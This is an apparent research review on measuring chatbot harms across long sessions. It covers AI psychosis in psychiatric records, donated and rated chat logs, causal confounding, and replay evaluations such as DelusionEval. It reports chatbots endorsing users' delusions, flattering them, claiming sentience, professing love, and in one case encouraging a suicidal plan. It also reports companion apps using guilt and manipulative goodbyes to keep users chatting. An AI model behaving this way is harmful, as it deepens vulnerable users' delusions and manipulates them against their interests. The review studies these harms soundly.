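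Sessions also differ in subject matter, which is easier to measure than distress. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If a service's longest sessions are mostly debugging, its pooled risk could fall with length even if the model behaves worse as sessions go on. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary between companies because their chatbots attract different people and also behave differently.

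### Psychiatric patients and chatbots

Clinical records can include clinicians' observations of a user's illness, which chat logs usually lack. Most of this research concerns "AI psychosis", an informal label for delusions and other psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during chatbot use.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), they reported 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, most often by worsening delusions. Staff did not ask about chatbots systematically, so the true number could be far higher. Mentions of harmful use rose over time, but in Aarhus University's press release about the study, *New research*, Østergaard attributed part of the rise to greater awareness among the staff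 who write the notes. According to the release, the study does not show a direct causal link.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers compared them with two other groups of patients with psychotic disorders:

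| Role of AI in the notes | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Ordinary use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 18% |

A first episode here means a patient's first psychiatric presentation with psychotic symptoms, and symptoms can begin long before that, so the 61% doesn't show that chatbots set off psychosis in healthy people. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. However, the raters worked from clinicians' notes rather than the chats.

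The way patients entered the study may also have widened the gap. A doctor who meets someone in a first episode is likely to ask what has changed recently, and a new habit of talking to a chatbot all night is a natural answer. A doctor may never note the same habit in a patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years. Long-term patients also tend to have thicker files, which are more likely to contain an incidental remark about recipes. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some kinds of case more than others.

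They also write that their overall rate of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's weekly estimates for psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things. Theirs is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, whose notes describe harm from a chatbot. OpenAI counted signs of illness whether or not the chatbot contributed to it. The timing of the cases is also weak evidence that GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter users, played a part. Although 24 of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released it in May 2024, those months make up more than half of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout.

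Clinicians disagree about how common such cases are. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the Vanderbilt team began its study after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of such patients that never came. Neither observation measures how common these cases are. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study from a German outpatient clinic, reports that roughly 25% to 50% of people in surveys use chatbots for their mental health, but that hardly any estimates exist for psychiatric patients. Without such estimates, nobody can tell whether people who become psychotic use chatbots more than other patients do.

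### Illness as a cause of heavy use

The same records could result from a chatbot validating odd ideas until they become delusions, or from an illness that came first and drew the person to the chatbot. An example of the first is a man with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, cited by Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, who asked ChatGPT about his son's homework and within three weeks was convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking formula. In support of the second, Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, though she also thinks that chatbots could make their psychosis worse. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then aggravates the illness.

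Early psychosis would make the two accounts hard to tell apart even with good records. The article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms of chatbot use, but adds that all three may come before a marked deterioration. Olisaeloka and colleagues name social withdrawal as an early warning sign. A student who stops seeing friends and talks to a chatbot until four in the morning could be showing the effects of the chatbot or the first symptoms of an illness that would have developed anyway.

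Heavy use and illness may also share a cause. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a medical professional with no history of psychosis who was taking prescription stimulants and began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep. Over another sleepless night, she pressed it for traces of her dead brother and came to believe that she could communicate with him. Lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis, and being awake all night leaves more time for a long session, which then causes further sleep loss. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

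Age is a simpler shared cause of chatbot use and psychosis. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 ask generative AI for mental health advice, and notes that psychosis most often begins at those ages. Even if seeking this advice were unrelated to psychosis, about a fifth of the people who became psychotic at that age would have asked a chatbot for it.

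Dated chat logs and medical records for the same patients could at least establish the order of events. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare the two. If a patient's messages were delusional before the chatbot endorsed anything, the chatbot cannot have started the delusion, though it may have strengthened it. Finding that the endorsement came first would be less conclusive, because early symptoms often go unrecorded.

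### Logs that users donate or rate

Studies of patients' chat logs depend on patients who agree to share them, and most chat data available outside chatbot companies comes from volunteers. Sometimes the selection is obvious, as in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals, where all 19 users had reported psychological harm. In other cases, researchers have surveyed both the people who shared their logs and those who did not, so they can estimate the selection.

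*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) studied users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with fictional characters. Its supplement compares the 237 participants who donated their chat histories with those who declined. With the other measured traits held constant, the odds of donating were about 50% higher for single people than for others, 46% higher for each additional point on a self-disclosure scale, and 17% lower for each additional point of well-being. Donors had also been using chatbots for longer.

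Intensity of use, which combines daily time, routine and attachment, is the most important predictor for studying long sessions. Each additional point lowered the odds of donating logs by about 43%. The supplement's text describes donors as having higher intensity, but the regression table and its caption both show lower intensity. If the table is right, the logs underrepresent heavy users and overrepresent unhappy users and those who confide in chatbots, so an average over these logs could be too high or too low.

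Donation is also a collider, because intensity of use and self-disclosure both influence it. Heavy users are generally reluctant to donate, and those who do are somewhat more likely to disclose a lot, so the two traits will look more closely linked among donors than among all users. Given the effect sizes reported here, the distortion would probably be small.

The researchers adjusted for donation with a Heckman selection model, a standard method from economics. One equation estimates each participant's probability of donating. A second predicts the outcome and allows unmeasured reasons for donating to be related to it. The published donation equation includes length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but leaves out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being. The method can account for omitted reasons if they follow the statistical distribution it assumes. It works best when the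 donation equation includes a variable that influences donation without directly influencing the outcome. Age and relationship status are doubtful candidates because both may affect well-being.

No such model can restore messages missing from a donated log. Participants could review their conversations and remove sensitive content before submitting them. This was a sensible protection, but they may have deleted the exchanges in which they disclosed a crisis or the chatbot responded badly.

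The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each reply give companies a larger source of volunteered data. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new Claude models. Signs of user vulnerability also rose substantially.

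The increase could have come from the new models or from a change in who rates conversations. Suppose that users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, 6,000 of them to complain about plain errors, and that 200 of the other 4,000 show disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the number of complaints, only 7,000 ratings remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 2.9% even though the number of such conversations is still 200. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. They add that users may have become more comfortable revealing their problems, in which case the vulnerability already existed and has only become visible.

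A change in topics cannot explain the whole increase in disempowerment potential. Conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships became more common, but disempowerment potential also increased within those subjects. The increase was also gradual, whereas a new model acting alone should have produced a sudden jump. A mixture of causes seems likely, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

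A company that looked for misbehavior mainly in conversations rated thumbs-down would tend to miss the users who were most convinced by it. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average on all three scales. The share was above average even when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It fell well below average only when they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments in ways that left signs of harm, often including regret. These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

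## How chatbot behavior makes sessions longer

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, and replies that people like may also keep them talking. The evidence that chatbot behavior lengthens sessions is weak in the chat logs of harmed users and strong in experiments on what happens after someone says goodbye, but those experiments cover only a few minutes.

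### Romantic messages and the rest of the conversation

Moore and colleagues found participants for their study of delusional spirals through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions. The 19 remaining logs contained 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the longest had 5,067.

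The researchers then wrote 28 codes for behaviors in the messages. Eighteen apply to the chatbot's messages (such as claiming to be sentient) and ten to the user's (such as expressing romantic interest). A language model scored every message from 0 to 10 on each applicable code. The researchers counted a code as present if the message scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

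Human raters read 560 messages to check the labels. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between the model and the human majority. Reliability varied greatly between codes. The model's kappa was 0.90 for romantic messages from the chatbot, but only 0.24 for messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the chat. Each of these two figures is based on just 20 messages.

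To relate the codes to length, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each one:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (relative position) + error.

Relative position is the fraction of the conversation completed at that message. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio of messages remaining when the code is present to messages remaining when it is absent. This ratio was above two for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. For chatbot claims of sentience, the paper describes the remaining conversation as "more than 50% as long", which presumably means more than 50% longer.

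The control for relative position undermines this result, because it depends on the final length. If a conversation has *L* messages in total, then at message *i* the relative position is *i*/*L* and the number of messages remaining is *L* − *i*. It follows that

messages remaining = *L* × (1 − relative position).

The regression compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations, where more messages can remain only if the whole conversation is longer. It therefore shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in conversations about twice as long. Suppose a 1,000-message conversation turns romantic only at message 900. The regression compares that message with message 90 of a 100-message conversation, so romance appears to increase the remaining length tenfold, from 10 messages to 100, even though the user had already stayed for almost 900 messages without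 it.

In one of the 19 logs, the user worked with the chatbot on a screenplay at great length, became attached to a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters, possibly in that order. The letters may well have prolonged the conversation, but they cannot explain how long it had already lasted. A better analysis would take all conversations that reached, say, message 50 and compare how much longer they lasted with and without a romantic message at that point.

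Even that comparison would not rule out the user's mood as the explanation, since a lonely person with a free evening may both declare love and keep chatting. The user's mood could also explain why sessions with romantic messages from the chatbot are longer, because those messages often follow the user's. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds.

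The regression also has no terms for individual users, and clustering by participant changes only the confidence intervals, not the estimate. Yet median conversation length varied from 6 to 196 messages across participants who shared more than one conversation.

Such differences alone can produce a large ratio. Suppose the logs contain 100 work conversations of 20 messages each and 10 personal ones of 200 messages each. A fifth of the messages in the personal conversations are romantic, and no message affects when people stop. The regression would still show about three and a half times as many messages remaining after a romantic message as after any other.

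Finally, every participant was a harmed user whose log contained delusions. Someone who flirts briefly with a chatbot and then logs off has no reason to join such a study. The link between romantic messages and long conversations could therefore be stronger or weaker among users in general.

The data fit the researchers' cautious suggestion that such topics may promote over-engagement or result from it. In their conclusion, however, the researchers state that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", a stronger claim that the regression cannot establish.

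### What happens after a goodbye

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot's reply from the effect of the user's mood. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support, focusing on the moment when a user tries to leave.

An audit of six companion apps used GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss, with a range from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. Since GPT-4o played the user in every app, these differences cannot be due to some apps attracting lonelier people.

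In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye message, which the chatbot answered with one of six randomly chosen replies. After the goodbye, they could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
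| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Role-played grab at the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies prolonged the chat. People were randomly assigned to the replies, so differences in mood or loneliness cannot explain the result. This is the clearest evidence that a chatbot's reply can make a session longer.

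Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained part of the increase in messages after all five replies, but enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers also read 250 of the chats that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, so the extra messages in these chats were usually not a sign of interest.

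In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues also randomly assigned the length of the earlier chat, to either 5 or 15 minutes. The hint worked about equally well after both. This suggests that the tactic does not depend on a long relationship, though the experiment did not test what happens after months of daily use. The researchers think that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen tactics based on guilt.

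The effects were also small compared with the sessions that cause the most concern. The most effective reply added about 82 seconds and three or four messages, whereas some conversations in the delusion study ran to more than a thousand messages. An app could use such replies at every goodbye, but the experiments did not test whether they would keep working. The participants were paid, were new to the chatbot, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to.

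Longer sessions don't necessarily mean more use overall. In another experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The grab at the user's arm raised the average rating from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, while the hint left it almost unchanged at 43. Some tactics may therefore lengthen the current session but reduce later use.

### How delusions persist from message to message

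Over several hours, a chatbot's replies might prolong a session more by changing what the user believes and wants to talk about than by delaying a goodbye. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in the logs of the same 19 users. About 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

In their statistical model, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, but its influence fades with each turn. The influence starts at β and falls to β × *e*^(−λ*k*) after *k* turns, halving every (ln 2)/λ turns. The researchers estimated β and λ separately for each direction of influence. They measured influence in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of an endorsement.

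| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is very strong at first but almost gone within a few turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages starts out weaker but lasts longer, and it accumulates because chatbots endorsed delusions so often. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion. These estimates fit the idea that accumulated context changes a model's behavior, since a model tends to stay consistent with claims it has already endorsed.

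The chatbot's influence on the user matters most for session length. When the researchers removed it from the model, the fit became much worse. But they note that this is evidence of Granger causality, which means only that one series of events helps predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. An unmeasured third factor can produce the same pattern.

The yes-or-no labels could hide such a factor. Suppose a user's messages grow steadily more grandiose but don't yet count as delusional. The chatbot endorses the theme, and the user's next message does count as delusional. In the data, the chatbot's endorsement comes first and seems to have caused the delusional message, even if the user would have sent it anyway. The model allows for stable differences between the 19 people, but not for a mood that builds over an evening.

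Mehta and colleagues modeled the content of messages, but not when people stopped writing them. Their results are relevant to session length only if people absorbed in a delusion talk longer, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### When a refusal ends the session

A chatbot can also shorten sessions by behaving well. A user who is told that his theory is wrong, or given a crisis line number, may close the window. The long sessions that remain will then be mostly those in which the chatbot went along with the user. Stopping is called informative when its timing is related to the risk under study, and the usual estimates of per-turn risk assume that the two are unrelated.

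Longer sessions can have higher misbehavior rates even if all users are alike. Suppose that 1,000 identical users tell a chatbot the same delusional story. Because language models generate text partly at random, the chatbot's first replies endorse the story in 200 sessions and question it in 800. In the first group, the chatbot stays consistent with its endorsement and misbehaves in 20% of later turns, compared with 2% in the second. After each turn, 95% of users in the first group continue, but only 85% in the second.

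At the start, the average per-turn risk is 5.6%. After 20 continuations, about 72 sessions remain in the first group and 31 in the second, and the average risk is 14.6%. The average rises because the chatbot's first response affects both its later replies and the length of the session. There is no user selection, and the risk does not rise within any session.

Informative stopping can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the company improves the chatbot's referrals to outside help, so that only 75% of the users in the second group continue after each turn. With fewer turns, there are fewer failures in total. But after 20 continuations only about three of these sessions remain, and the average risk at that point is now 19%. If the company monitored only late turns, it might conclude that the update had weakened the safeguards.

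Adversarial users, by contrast, tend to leave once the chatbot complies. An analyst who doesn't know why sessions ended therefore cannot tell whether the measured risk in long sessions is too high or too low. Chat logs rarely contain the reason. For example, a person who stops replying after receiving a hotline number may have called it, gone to sleep, or opened a new session to try again.

### Policy, message and dosage effects

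"Does the chatbot's behavior make things worse?" can mean several different things. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define them mathematically. They are political scientists interested in experiments where people talk with an AI, but their framework also fits ordinary chatbot use. Its main elements are:

- *U*, the user's traits, such as loneliness or a tendency to argue
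- *H*, the history, meaning everything both sides have written before the chatbot's next message
- *A*, the chatbot's next message
- π, the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next message for any history
- *Y*, an outcome measured after the conversation, such as how firmly the user believes a delusion the next day

*Y*(π) is the outcome a user would have under policy π, whether or not the user encountered that policy, and E is an average over users. Three of the effects the paper defines matter most here.

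| Effect | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | E[*Y*(π) − *Y*(π′)] | What if people talked with one model instead of another? |
| Message | E[*Y*(*H*, *a*) − *Y*(*H*, *a*′)] | What if the next reply were *a* instead of *a*′, after the same history? |
| Dosage | E[*Y*(*e*) − *Y*(*e*′)] | What if people received a larger or smaller total amount of something, such as flattery? |

A company can measure a policy effect by randomly assigning users to two models. The measurement is useful in practice, but it combines the effects of every difference between the models. If one model flatters more and also has longer sessions, the company can't tell from the policy effect how much of the harm came from the flattery and how much from the extra turns.

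The goodbye experiments measured a message effect on time spent after the goodbye. The researchers let each conversation develop freely and then randomized a single reply. Fresh and Shin recommend this kind of design for studying individual messages, but stress that the result applies only to the points in a conversation where the researchers intervene. For example, a hint that keeps users chatting after a goodbye might have no effect in the middle of an argument.

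Claims about long sessions are usually about dosage, for example that two hundred turns of validation do more harm than twenty. This effect is the hardest to measure because the user and the chatbot determine the dose together. Researchers also can't estimate it by multiplying the effect of a single message. In the experiment, one hint added three or four messages, but ten hints might add far fewer than thirty or forty if users learn to ignore them.

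Fresh and Shin's Proposition 1 explains what goes wrong when researchers estimate message effects from ordinary logs. They would like to compare two replies after the same history, but in real conversations different replies tend to follow different histories, which the users helped to create. The user's traits shape the history, the history shapes the reply, and the same traits also affect the outcome. The observed difference between users who received *a* and users who received *a*′ is therefore the true effect plus a bias. Among users with recorded history *h*, the bias is

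(E[*Y*(*h*, *a*) | *A* = *a*] − E[*Y*(*h*, *a*)]) − (E[*Y*(*h*, *a*′) | *A* = *a*′] − E[*Y*(*h*, *a*′)]).

The first bracket is the difference between the users who received *a* and all users with that history, if everyone had received *a*. The second bracket is the same difference for *a*′.

Suppose that 200 users have told a chatbot that they love it, and that researchers record nothing else about the conversations up to that point. Half of the users are deeply attached and will send 200 more messages whatever the chatbot replies. The other half are joking and will send 20 whatever it replies. The chatbot declares its love to 80 of the attached users and 20 of the joking ones. Users who receive a declaration then send 164 more messages on average, and the others send 56. The average for all 200 users would be 110 whether or not they all received a declaration, so the first group is 54 messages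 above that average and the second is 54 below it. The bias is therefore 108 messages, the entire observed difference.

The bias arises here because the researchers' record leaves out the wording that made a declaration of love more likely. In Fresh and Shin's framework, the user affects the model's reply only through the conversation history. If two users of the same model had identical histories, the model would be as likely to give any particular reply to one as to the other, and the bias would vanish. But long histories almost never repeat word for word, so researchers have to compare summaries, such as whether the user has expressed romantic interest. Anything relevant that a summary omits can bias the result.

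Outside researchers may not have the full history of a conversation. Data exported from ChatGPT can include hidden messages and alternative branches, which arise when a user edits a message or asks for a new reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation and left out the hidden messages, which they note can influence the replies users see. Users also choose between models, so their traits can affect the replies in ways that don't appear in the conversation's text.

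### Distress as both a confounder and a mediator

Even a complete record leaves a problem when the user's state changes during the session. Distress at turn 20 may result partly from what the chatbot wrote at turn 10 and may also influence what the chatbot writes next. It then mediates the effect of the earlier reply and confounds the effect of the later one.

Suppose that 2,000 users tell a chatbot at turn 10 that they fear someone is watching them. The chatbot endorses the fear for a randomly chosen half of them and questions it for the rest. By turn 20, 60% of the first group are in distress, compared with 20% of the second. In both groups, half of the distressed users and 10% of the others are still talking at turn 100. That amounts to 34% of the first group and 18% of the second, so endorsing the fear rather than questioning it raises the share who reach turn 100 by 16 percentage points.

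The endorsement lengthens sessions only by increasing distress. An analyst who compared only users who were equally distressed at turn 20 would find no difference between the two groups, and might wrongly conclude that the endorsement had no effect. In practice, the comparison could even make the endorsement appear to shorten sessions. Users who became distressed although the chatbot had questioned their fear probably had other reasons for distress, such as an existing illness, and might stay longer than equally distressed users whose fear it had endorsed.

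At turn 20 the chatbot replies again, now endorsing the fear for 70% of the distressed users and 20% of the others. This second reply has no effect on how long anyone stays, yet 38% of the 800 users who receive the second endorsement reach turn 100, compared with 18% of the 1,200 who do not. The analyst has to compare users with the same level of distress to find the correct effect, which is zero.

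Adjusting for distress therefore hides the real effect of the first reply, but without that adjustment the second reply appears to have an effect it doesn't have. Estimating the effect of the total number of endorsements (a dosage effect) requires avoiding both errors. Grouping users by their vulnerability before the session preserves the effect of the first reply but does not remove the false effect of the second, because the distress arose later. Weighting methods for confounders that change over time can avoid both errors, but they require measurements of the user's distress throughout the session.

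## Testing the same model on the same user messages with more or less history

Replay keeps the user's words fixed, so a researcher does not need to measure the user's distress. The researcher gives a model a recorded conversation up to some user message and scores the model's next reply. If the researcher repeats the test with more of the earlier conversation included, any systematic difference in the replies must come from the added history.

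### How replay works

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from the logs of 18 of the 19 users in their study of delusional spirals. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut each conversation into windows of up to 20 messages.
2. Give the tested model the window up to and including the first user message.
3. Score its reply for a particular behavior, such as endorsing a delusion.
4. Discard the reply, put the original chatbot's reply back in its place, and move on to the next user message.

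Because of the last step, the tested model's mistakes never build on one another. If it professes love in one reply, the next test still starts from whatever the original chatbot wrote. To study the effect of history, the researchers added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before the window and reran the test.

In the causal diagram, replay removes both arrows into session length. The researcher decides how much history the model receives, so neither the user's vulnerability nor the chatbot's misbehavior can affect it. Vulnerability still influences misbehavior through what the user writes, but the latest message is the same whether the history is short or long, so that message can't explain a difference in misbehavior between the two. The arrow from accumulated context to misbehavior remains. It covers both the number of earlier messages and their content. A longer history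 may also reveal a crisis that changes which replies are safe.

Researchers can also keep the history the same and change the model. Moore and colleagues chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion. In these, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. All three models answered the same people's messages, so these differences cannot come from one company attracting more vulnerable users.

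### Longer histories in DelusionEval

The evaluation contains 589 different histories, averaging about 19 messages. Moore and colleagues tested the effect of longer histories on GPT-5.4. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without added history and in 41.1% with 350 added messages (about 175 turns).

Selection by session length may still bias this comparison, although the experiment was designed to remove it. Many windows come too early in a conversation to have 350 messages before them. The researchers dropped those windows from the long-history test but apparently kept them in the baseline, since its 30.0% failure rate matches GPT-5.4's result on the full set. If half the windows had enough earlier messages, and GPT-5.4 failed in 41% of those and 19% of the others regardless of how much history it received, dropping the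 others would by itself raise the failure rate from 30% to 41%.

The remedy is to use the same windows at every history length. Moore and colleagues did this for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for the self-harm figure, which is based on 40 windows from six people at most.

The language model that judged each reply also read the whole history, so its error rate could differ between a 20-message transcript and a 370-message one. The researchers scored a reply to every user message in a window, so some of the "failures" may be replies to messages that didn't call for any mention of self-harm.

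The researchers preferred windows that a reader could understand without the earlier conversation, which made manual checking easier. This preference probably reduced the effect of history, because it underrepresented messages that depend heavily on something said an hour before, where history should matter most.

Moore and colleagues also asked whether longer histories matter only because they contain more bad replies for the model to imitate. They fitted a regression for each category of behavior:

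probability of the behavior = α + β₁ × (added messages / 100) + β₂ × (earlier share / 0.1) + error.

The earlier share is the proportion of chatbot replies in the history that showed the behavior being measured. With this share held constant, adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship replies, such as declarations of love, by about 6. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were indistinguishable from zero.

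The researchers conclude that length has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's accumulated behavior. The regression supports a narrower conclusion, because it controls for the share of earlier replies that were bad, not their number. If a fifth of the chatbot's replies endorse a delusion, a 100-message history contains about 10 endorsements and a 400-message history about 40. Because the share is the same in both, the regression would attribute any effect of the 30 extra endorsements to length. It would also attribute to length any effect of the user's own messages, or of love letters that make a later delusional reply more likely. The regression has no term for the individual window, so changes in which windows are included can also affect these estimates.

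### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

Moore and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the histories, most of which it had probably helped to write. It gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Sycophantic replies fell from 62.2% to 35.5%, and relationship replies from 67.0% to 36.0%. GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, GPT-5 about 8% and other labeled models 2%, while the source of the remaining 26% is unknown. Even so, the gap is too large to attribute easily to other models.

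The first of the researchers' two explanations is that they deliberately selected harmful conversations. For each behavior, they started with the 10% of windows where it was most frequent, and lowered the threshold for rare behaviors. Some of those windows will have been extreme partly by chance, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

This effect can be large. If a model endorses a delusion in a random half of its replies, a researcher could split its log into blocks of ten replies and keep the tenth of blocks with the most endorsements. The rate in those blocks will be about 77%, but it will return to about 50% if the same model answers the same messages again. In real logs, chance would account for less of the gap, because some conversations are about delusions and others are not, and much of the difference between blocks would therefore persist on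 a rerun.

The second explanation is that the replay left out features of the original service, such as hidden instructions from the company, memory of other conversations, or a different version of GPT-4o. The researchers used a version from November 2024, and OpenAI later released a much more sycophantic one. The replayed model also saw at most 20 messages, while the original chatbot could draw on the earlier conversation.

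The results for protective replies allow a rough test of whether selection explains the gap. Moore and colleagues selected some windows because the original chatbot had discouraged violence or self-harm. GPT-4o should therefore discourage harm less often in its new replies if selection explains the gap, but more often if the missing features had made the original chatbot less safe. GPT-4o discouraged violence in 7.2% of the new replies, compared with 19.1% of the originals, which fits selection. But it discouraged self-harm in 30.0%, compared with 28.0%, which fits neither explanation well. These figures come from only four and six users, so they can't settle the question.

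Both explanations are probably partly right. If selection causes the gap, the rerun gives a better estimate of GPT-4o's tendency on these messages than the original transcripts do. If missing features cause it, the rerun makes the chatbot look safer than it was for its users. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to replay windows chosen at random rather than by outcome.

### The same history given to five models

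Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that a long history can make some models more dangerous and others safer. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By turn 50, Lee and the chatbot were treating the simulation as a shared framework. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

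The researchers gave five models the same test messages after none of this history, the first 50 turns, or all 116 turns. Twelve test messages appeared at all three lengths, including a plan to stop psychiatric medication and a request for help withdrawing from family. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and four kinds of safe behavior, such as challenging the delusion or referring Lee to outside help.

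GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08 with the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase fell just short of statistical significance. By contrast, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79 before falling to 2.47 with the full history.

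One test message asked for ways to check whether reality was a simulation. With no history, GPT-5.2 suggested some tests of perception. After 50 turns, it refused and warned Lee that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk. The history contained both a pattern to continue and evidence that the user was ill, and the models differed in which of these influenced their replies more. The effect of a long conversation therefore depends on the model, even when the user and the messages are the same.

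GPT-4o's sharp deterioration also makes it more plausible that missing history explains part of the gap in DelusionEval. If its behavior depends so strongly on earlier messages, a rerun limited to 20 messages should look safer than the original.

These results come from one conversation and, in most cases, one reply per model, message and amount of history. When the researchers generated five more replies in two of the cases, Claude's stance was the same every time, while Grok encouraged a veiled suicidal plan in four replies and hedged in one. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history the model had received, which may have influenced their scores.

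*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the study for testing only five models and for using an adaptive script, in which Lee's messages responded to what the chatbot wrote. The adaptive script doesn't bias the comparison between models, because all five received the same finished text. But it makes it harder to tell which part of the history mattered, because Lee's beliefs became more extreme as the conversation went on.

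### Simulated users

In studies with simulated users, a language model plays the user and can react to each reply. This restores the feedback that replay removes, but the user's messages then differ between conversations.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 such conversations with nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way.

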